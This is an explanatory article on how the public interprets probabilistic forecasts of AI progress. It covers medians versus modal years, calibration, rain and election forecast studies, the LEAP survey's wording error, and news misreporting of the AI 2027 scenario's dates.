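# How the public understands probabilistic forecasts of AI progress

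## What does a probabilistic forecast of AI say?

A probabilistic forecast gives the chance of an outcome, or a range of outcomes with their chances. Weather services have issued such forecasts for decades ("a 30% chance of rain tomorrow"), and election analysts and seismologists make similar ones. For more than a decade, AI researchers and forecasters have made them about artificial intelligence, usually as the chance that machines will be able to do a specific thing by a given year. These forecasts are commonly called AI timelines. Properly, an AI timeline is a spread of dates, though in conversation people often use the term to mean a single year.

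These forecasts now reach voters, investors and people choosing a career, most of whom have no training in forecasting. Psychologists and meteorologists have studied how such readers interpret probabilities, mainly in forecasts of rain, elections and natural hazards and in financial advice. Only a few experiments have used forecasts about AI.

### A chance for a single event

The simplest probabilistic forecast attaches one number to one event. Metaculus is an online platform that combines its users' forecasts. By 2026, for example, the combined forecast of 129 users was an 87% chance that the research group that first develops artificial general intelligence (AGI) will belong to a for-profit corporation, and so a 13% chance that it will not. AGI is a loose name for AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

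The 87% expresses how strongly the forecasters expect the event, on a scale from impossible to certain. It can't be a count of how often a corporation gets there first, because nobody can rerun history. Someone who sincerely gives 87% should be equally willing to bet on the event or, for the same prize, on drawing a red ball from an urn of 87 red balls and 13 white ones.

To estimate the chance of rain, a meteorologist can look up many earlier days with similar conditions and count how many were rainy. Those days form a reference class, the set of cases used to calculate a percentage. The first AGI has no comparable set of earlier cases, so an estimate of its probability depends much more on judgment.

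### A spread of dates

A forecast about *when* something will happen needs more than one number. In the following invented example, a forecaster publishes a forecast at the end of 2026 of when AI will first be able to do all the work of a programmer.

| Year of arrival | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 18% | 18% |
| 2028 | 14% | 32% |
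| 2029 | 11% | 43% |
| 2030 | 9% | 52% |
| 2031 | 7% | 59% |
| 2032 | 6% | 65% |
| 2033 | 5% | 70% |
| Later or never | 30% | |

The middle column adds up to 100%. The right-hand column is its running total, the cumulative probability.

The modal year, the single year with the highest probability, is 2027. Yet the forecaster gives an 82% chance that the milestone will not arrive that year. A headline could accurately call 2027 "the most likely year", but it would be wrong to say that the forecaster expects the milestone in 2027. The largest entry in the table is "later or never", which cannot be the modal year because it is not a year.

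The median year is the year by which the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely as not to have been reached. Here it is 2030, because the running total passes 50% during that year. The mode and median differ by three years because the probability peaks early and then declines slowly. The forecast still gives a 48% chance that the milestone will be reached after 2030 or never. It has no average date, because "never" is not a date and can't be averaged.

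The median can also move later just because time passes, without the forecaster changing their mind. If 2027 ends with no such AI, and the forecaster has learned nothing else, the remaining chances must again add up to 100%, so each is divided by 0.82. The chance for 2028 rises from 14% to about 17%, and the running total now reaches 50% at the end of 2031, a year later than before.

Forecasters rarely publish a probability for every year. More often they give the chance of AGI by a few dates. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *My AI Opinions*, for example, puts it at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Subtraction gives a 25% chance that AGI arrives between 2027 and 2034, another 25% between 2034 and 2045, and 25% that it arrives after 2045 or never. The median is 2034. These three points do not show which single year the author thinks is most likely.

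### The milestone

These numbers are meaningful only if the forecaster defines the event being forecast, called the milestone. In the blog post, the milestone is AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. The post gives a separate forecast for how long after that AI will actually be doing at least half of such work, with a 25% chance that the delay is under three years and a 50% chance that it is under ten. Someone who hears "2034" and expects offices to be half empty that year has confused the date when AI becomes able to do the work with the date when it does the work.

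*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND that language models mostly drafted under human direction, distinguishes between when a capability first exists, when widespread products use it, and when it measurably affects society. On this account, a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

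Even carefully defined milestones that seem similar can get very different forecasts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 and was published two years later. Some respondents were asked about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others were asked about "full automation of labor", the point when machines could do the same for every *occupation*. Both definitions concern feasibility, not adoption. The combined answers gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. Since an occupation consists roughly of a set of tasks, the two dates ought to be close together. Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what explains the gap, though the wording and order of the questions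 may have contributed. Readers therefore need to know which milestone each year refers to.

### The forecasts that reach the public

Many of the figures in the news come from surveys of researchers. The latest survey in the same series as the 2023 one was published in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, it gives a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042 and a 50% chance of the automation of all occupations by 2098. The 1,580 researchers in the analysis answered in December 2024, so the forecast was more than a year and a half old when it was published. About one in ten of those invited replied, and the surveyors think people at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented.

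Respondents to these surveys give pairs of years and probabilities. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes how analysts turn these pairs into one curve by fitting a continuous distribution to each person's answers and then combining the distributions. In the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each respondent's three pairs and averaged the resulting curves. Their median of 2047 is the year in which the averaged curve reaches 50%. It does not mean that half of the researchers expect the machine by 2047, and the individual curves vary widely.

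A standing panel questions the same people again and again, so that later events can test their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute runs one, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, and published its first results in November 2025. One milestone was that AI would help solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. Sarma and colleagues cite the result as a sign of how far experts differ: a quarter of them put the chance at 81% or higher, and another quarter at 30% or lower. (The panel's question about slow and rapid scenarios took a less usual form, and its percentages are not plain probabilities.)

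Forecasting platforms update continuously, so a quoted forecast needs the date it was read. Metaculus has carried the question *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* since 2020. In one reading from 2026, the combined forecast of about 1,900 users had a median of 8 November 2030, with quartiles of 26 March 2028 and October 2036 in brackets. This means the users gave a 25% chance that the system would arrive before the earlier bracketed date and a 25% chance that it would arrive after the later one or never. The exact day in November is a by-product of the calculation and carries no information. A copy of the question on another site, under the same title, lists several tests that one system must pass, including a two-hour conversation in which human judges try to identify it as a machine. Metaculus also has a question about "weakly general" AI,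 whose median in that reading was September 2027, about three years earlier.

Platforms have to choose criteria that somebody can check. Sarma and colleagues argue that this narrows the target and probably makes the dates earlier than those in surveys with broader definitions. The gap between a platform's 2030 and a survey's 2042 therefore seems to reflect this difference in definitions, not just disagreement about the speed of AI.

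Scenario reports instead follow one possible course of events in detail. The best known is *AI 2027*, published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. In its scenario, AI systems automate AI research, and many readers took the year in the title for a prediction. Company heads tend to give a date or a short range in a speech or interview. At Davos in January 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted models that perform at the level of Nobel laureates across multiple fields within one to two years.

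In that form, Amodei's range doesn't include a probability that the truth lies within it. Listeners have to guess whether that probability is 50%, 95% or something else. A scenario, however detailed, also has no probability unless its writers attach one. These two kinds of forecast are the easiest to retell, and they most often reach an audience without any probabilities.

### Checking a forecast against events

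Probabilistic forecasters are judged by their calibration, which is how closely the chances they state match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives each of twenty events a 70% chance and fourteen happen, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. If nineteen happen, the forecaster was too cautious, even though that record might look more impressive.

Calibration alone does not measure how much a forecaster knows. If fourteen of twenty events happen, a forecaster who gave each event 70% is well calibrated. A forecaster who gave 100% to the fourteen that happened and 0% to the other six is just as well calibrated and far more useful. The Brier score distinguishes between them. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² =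 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not.

Over the twenty events, the 70% forecaster averages 0.21, where lower is better, and the forecaster who knew every result scores 0. Answering 50% every time averages 0.25. Answering 90% every time also averages 0.25, because it scores 0.81 on each of the six events that didn't happen. When events come true 70% of the time, repeating 70% scores better than repeating any other answer, so forecasters can expect to score best by stating what they really believe.

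Both measures need many forecasts, because a single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. Suppose the programmer AI from the invented table arrives in 2027, an outcome the forecaster gave an 18% chance. The forecast would look wrong, but about 18 of every 100 events given an 18% chance by a well-calibrated forecaster will happen.

A single outcome can still shift the balance between two forecasters a little. If one gave 18% to arrival in 2027 and a rival gave 36%, arrival that year would favour the rival by two to one. Non-arrival would favour the first forecaster by only 82 to 64, or about 1.3 to one.

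A rain forecaster can check hundreds of forecasts against results in a year. Sarma and colleagues find that too few AI forecasts have resolved to check their calibration, and that experts necessarily have no track record on the arrival of AGI. Metaculus has been well calibrated on the questions that have been settled, but Sarma and colleagues think success on short-term questions does not guarantee accuracy about an unprecedented event. The researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. If it has not arrived by the end of 2027, that will be the outcome they considered 90% likely, and it will provide very little evidence about whether 50% was right for 2047.

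## What do people think a stated chance means?

People hear probabilities about rain more often than about almost anything else, and researchers have studied how people interpret them since at least 1980. For *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (2005), Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues interviewed 750 people in public places in New York, Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens. They asked each person to imagine a forecast of "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" and pick the best and the worst of three explanations: it will rain in 30% of the region, for 30% of the time, or on 30% of the days like tomorrow.

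Meteorologists mean something close to the third explanation, "days": when the weather is like today's, at least a trace of rain falls the next day in three cases out of ten. About two thirds of the New Yorkers chose this explanation. In the European cities only a fifth to a third did, and the most common choice was "time". The Europeans also picked "days" most often as the *worst* of the three explanations, and one person in Milan called a percentage of days "most absurd".

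Hearing such forecasts for years seems to help only a little. New Yorkers had been hearing them since 1965 and did best, but people in Amsterdam had been hearing them since 1975 and still mostly chose "time". Gigerenzer and colleagues also calculated the share of each person's life during which local media had given chances of rain. The correlation between this share and choosing "days" was 0.2, which accounts for about 4% of the variation between people.

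How often people seem to misunderstand a stated chance depends on how researchers ask. Gigerenzer's list had no option such as "it may or may not rain, and probably won't", so someone who correctly understood the forecast that way had to choose among three less natural sentences. For *How Forecasts Expressing Uncertainty are Perceived by UK Students*, Peachey, Schultz and colleagues asked 92 students in Manchester to explain "a 60% chance of rain tomorrow" in their own words. Two thirds restated it in some form and 4% gave the "days" reading. Few mentioned area, time or amount. A restatement reveals little about understanding, since it can come from someone who finds the meaning obvious or from someone who has no idea what the forecast means.

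Susan Joslyn, a psychologist at the University of Washington, avoided this problem by asking people what follows from the forecast. She and her colleagues ran three experiments with more than 450 college students in the rainy Pacific Northwest. According to the University of Washington, students in the first experiment saw a forecast with a chance of rain and were asked how much of the time it would rain and over how much of the area. The right answer to both questions was "can't tell from this forecast". Only 43% gave that answer both times, compared with 52% in a later experiment.

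It is less clear how much the mistake affects what people do. Gigerenzer and colleagues asked at what chance of rain people would take an umbrella on an hour's errand. The average was 56% for those who had chosen "days", 54% for "time" and 51% for "region". Joslyn's students who misread the forecast were more likely to say they would carry an umbrella or wear a hooded jacket. Both results are in the expected direction, because anyone who thinks some rain is certain has more reason to prepare. But the differences between the umbrella averages are small, and people in both studies were only imagining what they would do.

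### Three explanations for the confusion

In *Misinterpretations of Precipitation Probability Forecasts*, Allan Murphy, Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980) asked 79 residents of Eugene, Oregon, mostly college students, to interpret a 30% forecast of rain. A majority misunderstood it. The researchers concluded that the respondents understood probabilities well enough but were confused about which event the forecast described. "Rain" might mean rain at the listener's own house or rain anywhere in the county. On a day of scattered showers, there can be a 30% chance of rain at the house even when rain is nearly certain somewhere in the county.

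Even people trying to clear up the confusion can get the definition wrong. The US National Weather Service defines its percentage as the chance of measurable rain at any given point in the forecast area. Gigerenzer and colleagues found an Italian website, for the town of Sirmione on Lake Garda, that warned readers against the "time" and "region" readings but then explained a 70% forecast as the chance of rain *somewhere* in the region. Rain somewhere in the region is a different event from rain at a given point, and is at least as likely.

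Gigerenzer and colleagues instead argue that people misunderstand the probability of a single event because it does not come with a reference class, so they supply their own. Their example is a psychiatrist who used to tell patients that Prozac gave them a "30–50% chance" of developing a sexual problem. He meant that three to five of every ten patients would have trouble, but many patients thought something would go wrong in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters. The misunderstanding lasted because neither side had any reason to notice it.

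A forecaster should define the event if it is unclear and, if the reference class is missing, say what the percentage counts, as the psychiatrist did when he began to speak of three to five patients in ten. Forecasters of AI timelines can fully follow only the first suggestion, because the first AGI has no earlier cases to count. A young woman in Athens gave Gigerenzer's interviewers a wording that doesn't require past cases: "If we had 100 lives, it would rain in 30 of these tomorrow." This wording also works quite well for AI, though it is a way of picturing a belief, and nobody can count the lives.

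Joslyn's explanation is that thinking about uncertainty takes effort. Someone deciding whether to take a coat has to hold several outcomes in mind, with their chances and consequences. It is easier to settle on one outcome and treat it as certain, and Joslyn suspects that people sometimes don't notice they have done so. Psychologists call this a deterministic construal error, in which the listener turns a statement about *whether* something will happen into a definite statement about something else, such as how long it will last. The "time" and "region" readings are both examples, because both imply that it will certainly rain. In Joslyn's third experiment, students made fewer such errors when the forecast also gave the chance of *no* rain. This favours her account, since the extra phrase reminds people that it may not rain but supplies no reference class and does little to define the event.

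These explanations can all be partly right. Gigerenzer and colleagues also suggest a motive that fits Joslyn's account. People want to know where, when and how much it will rain, so they may hear the percentage as an answer to one of those questions.

Even trained meteorologists can be confused about what a stated chance means. Robert Mureau of the Royal Dutch Meteorological Institute told Gigerenzer and colleagues that his institute found striking confusion when it asked people, including meteorologists, about its forecasts. Its website at the time explained a chance of 30–70% as both "possible" and "in some places".

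### A chance of winning and a share of the vote

People can make a similar mistake with election forecasts, where the stakes are higher, because a candidate's expected vote share and chance of winning are both percentages. Suppose a forecaster expects the leader in a two-person race to get 52% of the vote, and the forecaster's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two points. About two thirds of such forecasts land within two points of the result. The leader loses only if the forecast is more than two points too high, which happens about 16% of the time, so the leader has an 84% chance of winning. If the standard deviation were four points, that chance would be 69%.

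Someone who mistakes an 84% chance of winning for 84% of the vote will expect a landslide, even though the leader would lose about one time in six. In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) described an invented race to Americans, giving some a projected vote share and others a chance of winning. Those given the chance of winning were more confident that the leader would win, and some participants confused the two percentages.

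Greater certainty can be justified. A reader who sees a projected vote share of 52% may think of a coin toss when the forecaster is fairly confident, and stating the chance of winning corrects that false impression. Readers' confusion of the two numbers is more troubling.

Westwood and colleagues also claimed that such forecasts keep people from voting. In a game in which participants paid to vote and gained money if their side won, lopsided chances of winning reduced voting, while projected vote shares had no clear effect. In survey data from 2016, people who expected a decisive result were also less likely to report having voted. But money was almost the only reason to vote in the game, whereas real voters also act out of duty, habit and loyalty, and many of them never look at a forecast. The survey result is a correlation, and people who care less about an election may both pay less attention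 to how close it is and stay at home. The experiments are good evidence about how people read a chance of winning, but much weaker evidence about whether forecasts changed turnout in any real election.

### When 50% means "I don't know"

A median year is the year by which an event is given a 50% chance of happening, so this percentage turns up in the news more than any other. In ordinary speech, "it's fifty-fifty" can be a considered estimate, but it can also mean that the speaker doesn't know.

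In *Fifty–Fifty = 50%?*, Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999) found that people asked to come up with a probability themselves answer exactly 50% suspiciously often, but less so when they can mark their answer on a printed scale from 0 to 100. In *Measuring Risk Perceptions*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012) asked roughly a thousand people to estimate their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, and then to say whether each answer was a good estimate or they didn't know. People who answered 50% were more likely to say they didn't know than those who gave other numbers. This use of 50% was more common among people with less schooling and less skill with numbers.

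These studies concern the numbers that people give, and nobody seems to have checked whether people interpret an expert's 50% in the same way. Someone who says "fifty-fifty" to mean "I don't know" could easily take "a 50% chance of AGI by 2034" as an admission that the forecaster has no idea. But most of the information in that forecast is in the year, since a forecaster with no idea would have no reason to say 2034 rather than 2084.

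The percentage people give for a risk can also depend on how they are asked. In the online forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) describes an earlier survey by the same institute about the risk of human extinction by 2100. When respondents had to answer with a percentage, the median was 5%. When they had to answer in the form "1 in X", with the chance of events like a lightning strike as a guide, it was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller. The 5% was therefore not a settled estimate, and a member of the public who hears an expert say "5%" may not have a steady sense of how big that risk is.

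### Words in place of numbers

Many forecasts reach the public without a numerical probability. *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of its expert panel, collects several by the heads of AI companies. In January 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI thought that AGI would "probably" be developed during Donald Trump's second term. In August 2025, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected something that could reasonably be called AGI "maybe in the next five to 10 years, possibly the lower end of that".

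Words such as "likely" are verbal probabilities, and the best evidence on how people read them comes from climate science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research for the world's governments, gives these words fixed meanings. "Very likely" means a chance of at least 90%, "likely" at least 66%, "unlikely" at most 33% and "very unlikely" at most 10%. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) describes a study in which volunteers read sentences from one of the panel's reports and said what probability they thought the authors had in mind.

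Readers gave widely different answers. They also tended towards the middle of the scale, putting "very likely" too low and "very unlikely" too high. Giving them the official table of definitions did not correct this. In *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World*, Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) repeated the exercise in 24 countries and 17 languages and found the same tendency. Readers came closer to the intended meaning when the sentence included the numerical range beside the word.

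If the climate results carry over to AI forecasts, many readers would take "very likely by 2030" to mean a chance not far above 50%. The variation between readers may do more harm than the average error. One listener can take Altman's "probably" to mean 55% and another 90%, and both will believe they have heard the same forecast. Unlike the climate panel, Altman and Hassabis have not published a table defining their terms as probabilities.

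Journalists and forecasters also translate in the other direction, from numbers into words. The Dutch weather website that Gigerenzer and colleagues examined described a 10–30% chance as "almost none", which few people would say of a 30% chance that a plane will crash. An Italian meteorologist told them that journalists in his country turned percentages into "it will rain" or "it will not rain". In this way a forecast of 30% becomes a forecast of no, with nothing left in it to show that the forecaster had allowed for a yes. (Phrases such as "unlikely" and "some chance" also direct attention to different outcomes, which affects how people judge the forecaster afterwards.)

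### "A 30% chance of human-level AI by 2030"

An expert who says there is a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2030 means that it could exist by then but probably won't. The studies of rain and election forecasts suggest that a listener might misunderstand this in several ways.

| What the listener hears | What the listener then expects | Closest parallel in rain forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of experts think it will happen by 2030 | A dispute in which one camp is right | "3 out of 10 meteorologists believe it will rain" |
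| AI will do 30% of human tasks by 2030 | Partial automation, for certain | Rain in 30% of the region |
| AI will be 30% of the way to human level by 2030 | Steady progress, with arrival some years later | Rain for 30% of the time |
| It won't happen by 2030 | No human-level AI | "It will not rain" |

Researchers have repeatedly tested the "region" and "time" readings of rain forecasts. Several people in New York and Berlin gave the reading about meteorologists when Gigerenzer's interviewers asked for an explanation in their own words. Nobody appears to have run the equivalent experiment with a forecast about AI, so the left-hand column lists guesses. We don't know how common each reading is, or whether some other mistake is more common than any of them.

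People may misunderstand AI forecasts more often than rain forecasts. Rain either falls or doesn't, but human-level AI sounds like a matter of degree, so people could more easily misread a 30% chance of it as "30% of the way there". Reports about AI also use several kinds of percentage, often side by side. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which reports the institute's first surveys of its panel, has four kinds in one paragraph of its summary. The median expert expects AI to assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030, which is a share of work. The median expert also expects AI to reach 75% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, which is a score. Then 23% of experts expect AI to master that test, which is a share of experts. Finally, the median expert gives a 60% chance that AI will solve or help to solve one of the Millennium Prize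 Problems by 2040, and only this figure is the chance of a single event. Readers have to change how they interpret "per cent" three times in the paragraph.

People who work with surveys can also make the first misreading in the table. If 100 experts each gave a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2030, the average would be 30%, but none of them would say yes when asked whether it will happen by then. If 30 of the experts were certain that it will happen and 70 were certain that it won't, the average would still be 30%, but 30 of them would say yes. A reader who sees only the average cannot tell whether the experts are all unsure or completely disagree.

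News reports sometimes further blur the difference between a stated chance and the share of people who give it. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, many headlines in January 2024 said that researchers saw a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. The figure came from Grace and colleagues' survey of 2,778 researchers, where it was the median answer to a question about extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human control. "Researchers think there's a 5% chance" makes it sound as if they all agreed on a figure. The paper's abstract accurately reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, but a sentence with both kinds of percentage is easy to garble from memory.

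### The expert panel and its 23%

In November 2025, the staff of the Forecasting Research Institute made a mistake of this kind about their own survey. They had written three scenarios for the state of AI at the end of 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI is a capable assistant that handles basic research and routine tasks. In the "rapid" scenario, it can surpass the best human minds, write a novel good enough to win a prize, and do years of research in months or even days. The "moderate" scenario lies between them.

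In the first version of their report, released on 10 November, Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely resemble the rapid scenario, and a 28% chance for the slow one. The institute's announcement dropped the words about resemblance and gave a plain "23% chance" of a rapid scenario. People wanted a number like this because it seemed to give experts' odds that AI would transform the world within five years. Most of the survey's other questions concerned particular milestones and quantities.

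But the institute had asked its experts to predict a share of votes, not the odds of each scenario. Its question was "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for the progress made by then. (LEAP is the panel's acronym.) The institute plans to put the three scenarios to the panel, or one like it, in December 2030 and count the votes.

The roundabout wording made sense because people in 2030 may well disagree about which scenario came closest. A plain question about the chance of rapid progress would then have no agreed answer to score the forecasts against. A vote has a definite result, which the institute can use to find out who forecast well and reward them.

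Bouchard noticed the discrepancy after first criticising the report on other grounds. Two experts who are 51% and 99% sure that 30% of the panel will choose "slow" should both answer 30%, so the answer doesn't show how confident either of them is. Bouchard compared this to the difference between a vote share and a chance of winning. If an election model's forecast is that Joe Biden will get 55% of the vote, his chance of winning is not 55%.

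One of the report's authors replied in the forum discussion. The author agreed to restore the words "best matching", which the institute had left out of some of its summaries, but at first defended treating the answers as probabilities. A second critic, who writes under the name titotal, then took up the argument with the institute. In the resulting account, titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, separates three questions that are easy to mix up:

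- What is the chance that progress will be rapid?
- What is the chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice?
- What share of the panel will choose "rapid"?

The experts were asked the last of these questions. A footnote in the report described the second, and the main text presented the results as if the experts had been asked the first.

Suppose an expert believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. Because panels can be wrong, the expert also thinks there is a 90% chance that the panel's most common choice will be "rapid" if progress is rapid, and a 20% chance if it isn't. The expert would then answer 23% to the first question and 0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20, or about 36%, to the second.

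For the share of votes, let *p* be the chance of rapid progress, *a* the share of the panel that will choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and *b* the share that will choose it anyway if progress is not. On average the share will be

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*.

With *p* at 23%, *a* at 85% and *b* at 20%, this comes to about 35%, close to the figure in titotal's example. If the whole panel will recognise rapid progress when it comes, and nobody will think they see it when it hasn't (*a* = 100%, *b* = 0), the formula gives the expert's 23%, and the institute's first wording would have been harmless.

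Even this assumes that the expert reports an average. The best answer depends on the scoring rule. If the institute penalises the square of the error, the expert should give the average, 35%. If it penalises the plain size of the error, the expert should give the median outcome, which is 20% because progress will probably not be rapid. According to titotal, the institute used squared errors, but it seems unlikely that many people worked this out in the middle of a long survey. The question and its scenarios ran to three and a half pages, with no reminder at the end of what the percentages meant.

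By 2 December the institute had corrected the report and the announcement to say that the average expert "thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists will say" that the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. The new wording matches the question, but it may not match what the experts had in mind when they answered. One respondent, a superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments), admitted in the discussion that he had thought the question was about the chance that a scenario would win the most votes. Members of the public answered the same question, and titotal doubts that they all understood it. Nobody can now tell how many respondents gave their own chance of rapid progress instead, but if most did, the original wording describes their beliefs better than the corrected one.

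The dispute concerned one question out of 18, and both sides thought the correction worth making. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, told titotal that each of its five main findings rested on several pieces of evidence and that the point had no large effect on them. He also defended asking experts to predict the panel's votes. Even if a stubborn expert will say "rapid" whatever happens, Karger would find it useful to know how that expert thinks everyone else will vote. titotal accepted that the rest of the report stood, but answered that readers cannot tell from one such number what an expert believes about AI and what the expert believes about the panel. An expert who predicts that half the panel will choose "rapid" may think rapid progress has a 50% chance, or may think that panels vote more or less at random. titotal suggested also asking for the plain probability, even though nobody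 can score it.

The old wording is still online despite the correction. Another website hosts a copy of the report's first version, and an automatically generated summary below the corrected announcement states that experts give "only a 23% chance" of very rapid progress by 2030.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a later round in which the staff did ask for a probability. Panellists gave the chance that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert answered 80%. This is the probability of a single event, but the event still depends on the panel's judgement. An expert who is 95% sure that AGI will exist by then but expects colleagues to keep disputing it could consistently answer 80%.

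## How do people read a spread of possible dates?

A spread of dates doesn't fit into a headline, so headlines usually give a single year. Readers then have to guess whether it is the most likely year, the median or a firm prediction. Nobody appears to have tested experimentally how the public reads a spread of dates for AI. The best evidence is how journalists reported one, the forecast behind the scenario report *AI 2027*.

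### The year in the title

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) presents its forecast as a story. In early 2027, AI systems at a fictional American company are close to automating all coding. Over about a year, they improve themselves into superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The story has two endings. In one, the company keeps racing a Chinese rival and the AIs kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and ends up with AIs that share human goals.

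A story needs a date for every event, so the authors had to choose one. They began writing in early 2024, when the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had a median of 2027 for AGI. According to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a January 2026 post by the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that published the scenario, his median moved to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication. His co-author Eli Lifland's median was 2031. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an interview on the podcast AXRP, Lifland said that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work, and that everyone on the team still considered 2027 one of the most likely years. So 2027 began as Kokotajlo's median and ended up as roughly the whole team's modal year. As in the invented programmer forecast, a long tail of later dates pushed the medians past 2027.

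A story that takes the most likely option at every step can itself be unlikely. Lifland's example was a 3% chance each month that something very strange happens. A writer who picks the likelier option every month will never include a strange event, even though the chance of at least one over three years is about 67%. The team therefore knowingly included details it thought improbable. Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the AIs have in the story.

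*AI 2027* did state its uncertainty, though not where most people would see it. The introduction describes the story as one of many possible futures, but also as a "best guess", with "predictive accuracy" as the goal. *Introducing AI 2027*, the launch post on co-author Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Lifland told AXRP that the team wrote two endings partly because a single one might have made them look more confident than they were. But both endings branch off from the same fast-moving 2027, so they convey doubt only about how the story ends, not about when it happens.

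AI 2027 has carried a note in its introduction since 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication. In it, the authors wrote that they did not know exactly when AGI would be built, and that 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year, with medians "somewhat longer". Kokotajlo's median was one year later than 2027, and Lifland's was about four years later.

### An old mode and a new median

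At the end of December 2025 the group released a new forecasting model, and in January several news outlets reported that it had pushed back its dates. In its post, the AI Futures Project said this coverage contained substantial errors. It said the Guardian, the Daily Mirror and the business magazine Inc. had implied that the authors were once confident of 2027. It also said four newspapers, including the Guardian and the Washington Post, had compared the old modal year with a date from the new model, and that the Post had also compared it with Kokotajlo's new median. According to the group, the same four had implied that dates calculated with Lifland's settings were Kokotajlo's own view.

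Comparing a forecast's mode with its median can suggest a delay when the forecast hasn't changed. A journalist who quoted the invented forecast's mode one week and its median the next would report a three-year delay.

The group had moved its dates later, but by less than the coverage suggested. If a year given without a month means the middle of that year, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved by about two and a half years between April 2025 and January 2026, from 2028 to December 2030. Lifland's moved by about three and a half years, from 2031 to January 2035.

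The date from the new model was harder to interpret, because it was neither a mode nor a median. The model has many uncertain inputs, such as how quickly AI improves. To get a median, the group runs it many times with different inputs and finds the date by which half the runs have reached the milestone. The website instead showed the result of one run with every input at its middle value, which can give quite a different date. Suppose progress has two stages, each equally likely to take one, two or six years. A single run with each stage at its middle value of two years gives a total of four years. But the nine equally likely combinations take 2, 3, 3, 4, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 12 years, so the median is seven.

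The website's choice of inputs also mattered, because Lifland's and Kokotajlo's medians were about four years apart. The site used Lifland's by default and said so in its top left corner, but the group has since switched the default to Kokotajlo's. The group also concedes that the comparison was "tricky", because it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

Some of the complaints fit the articles better than others. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*, from one of the four newspapers, correctly describes 2027 as "the most likely year that AI could automate coding" in the old forecast. But the reporter later contrasts the scenario's superintelligence in late 2027 with a "revised prediction" of 2034. The same sentence puts the delay at about three years, which is close to how far the medians for AGI had moved, but 2027 to 2034 is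 seven years. The article also quotes Kokotajlo saying that the group's timelines were already longer than 2027 at publication, which could have prevented the mistake. The complaint about Lifland's settings is less fair here, because the reporter attributes 2034 to the group's model and gives Kokotajlo's own date as "around 2030".

The Independent also published a bullet-point summary, which drops the words "most likely" and says the project "initially predicted" that AI could develop superintelligence by 2027.

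Inc.'s article is much less accurate. *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), as a blog reposted it, begins by claiming that Kokotajlo "predicted the end of the world would happen in April 2027". In the scenario, the deaths come in 2030, and only in one of the two endings. The article then gives 2034 as Kokotajlo's new forecast for superintelligence. That looks like the figure from Lifland's settings again, although the group did not accuse Inc. of this mistake.

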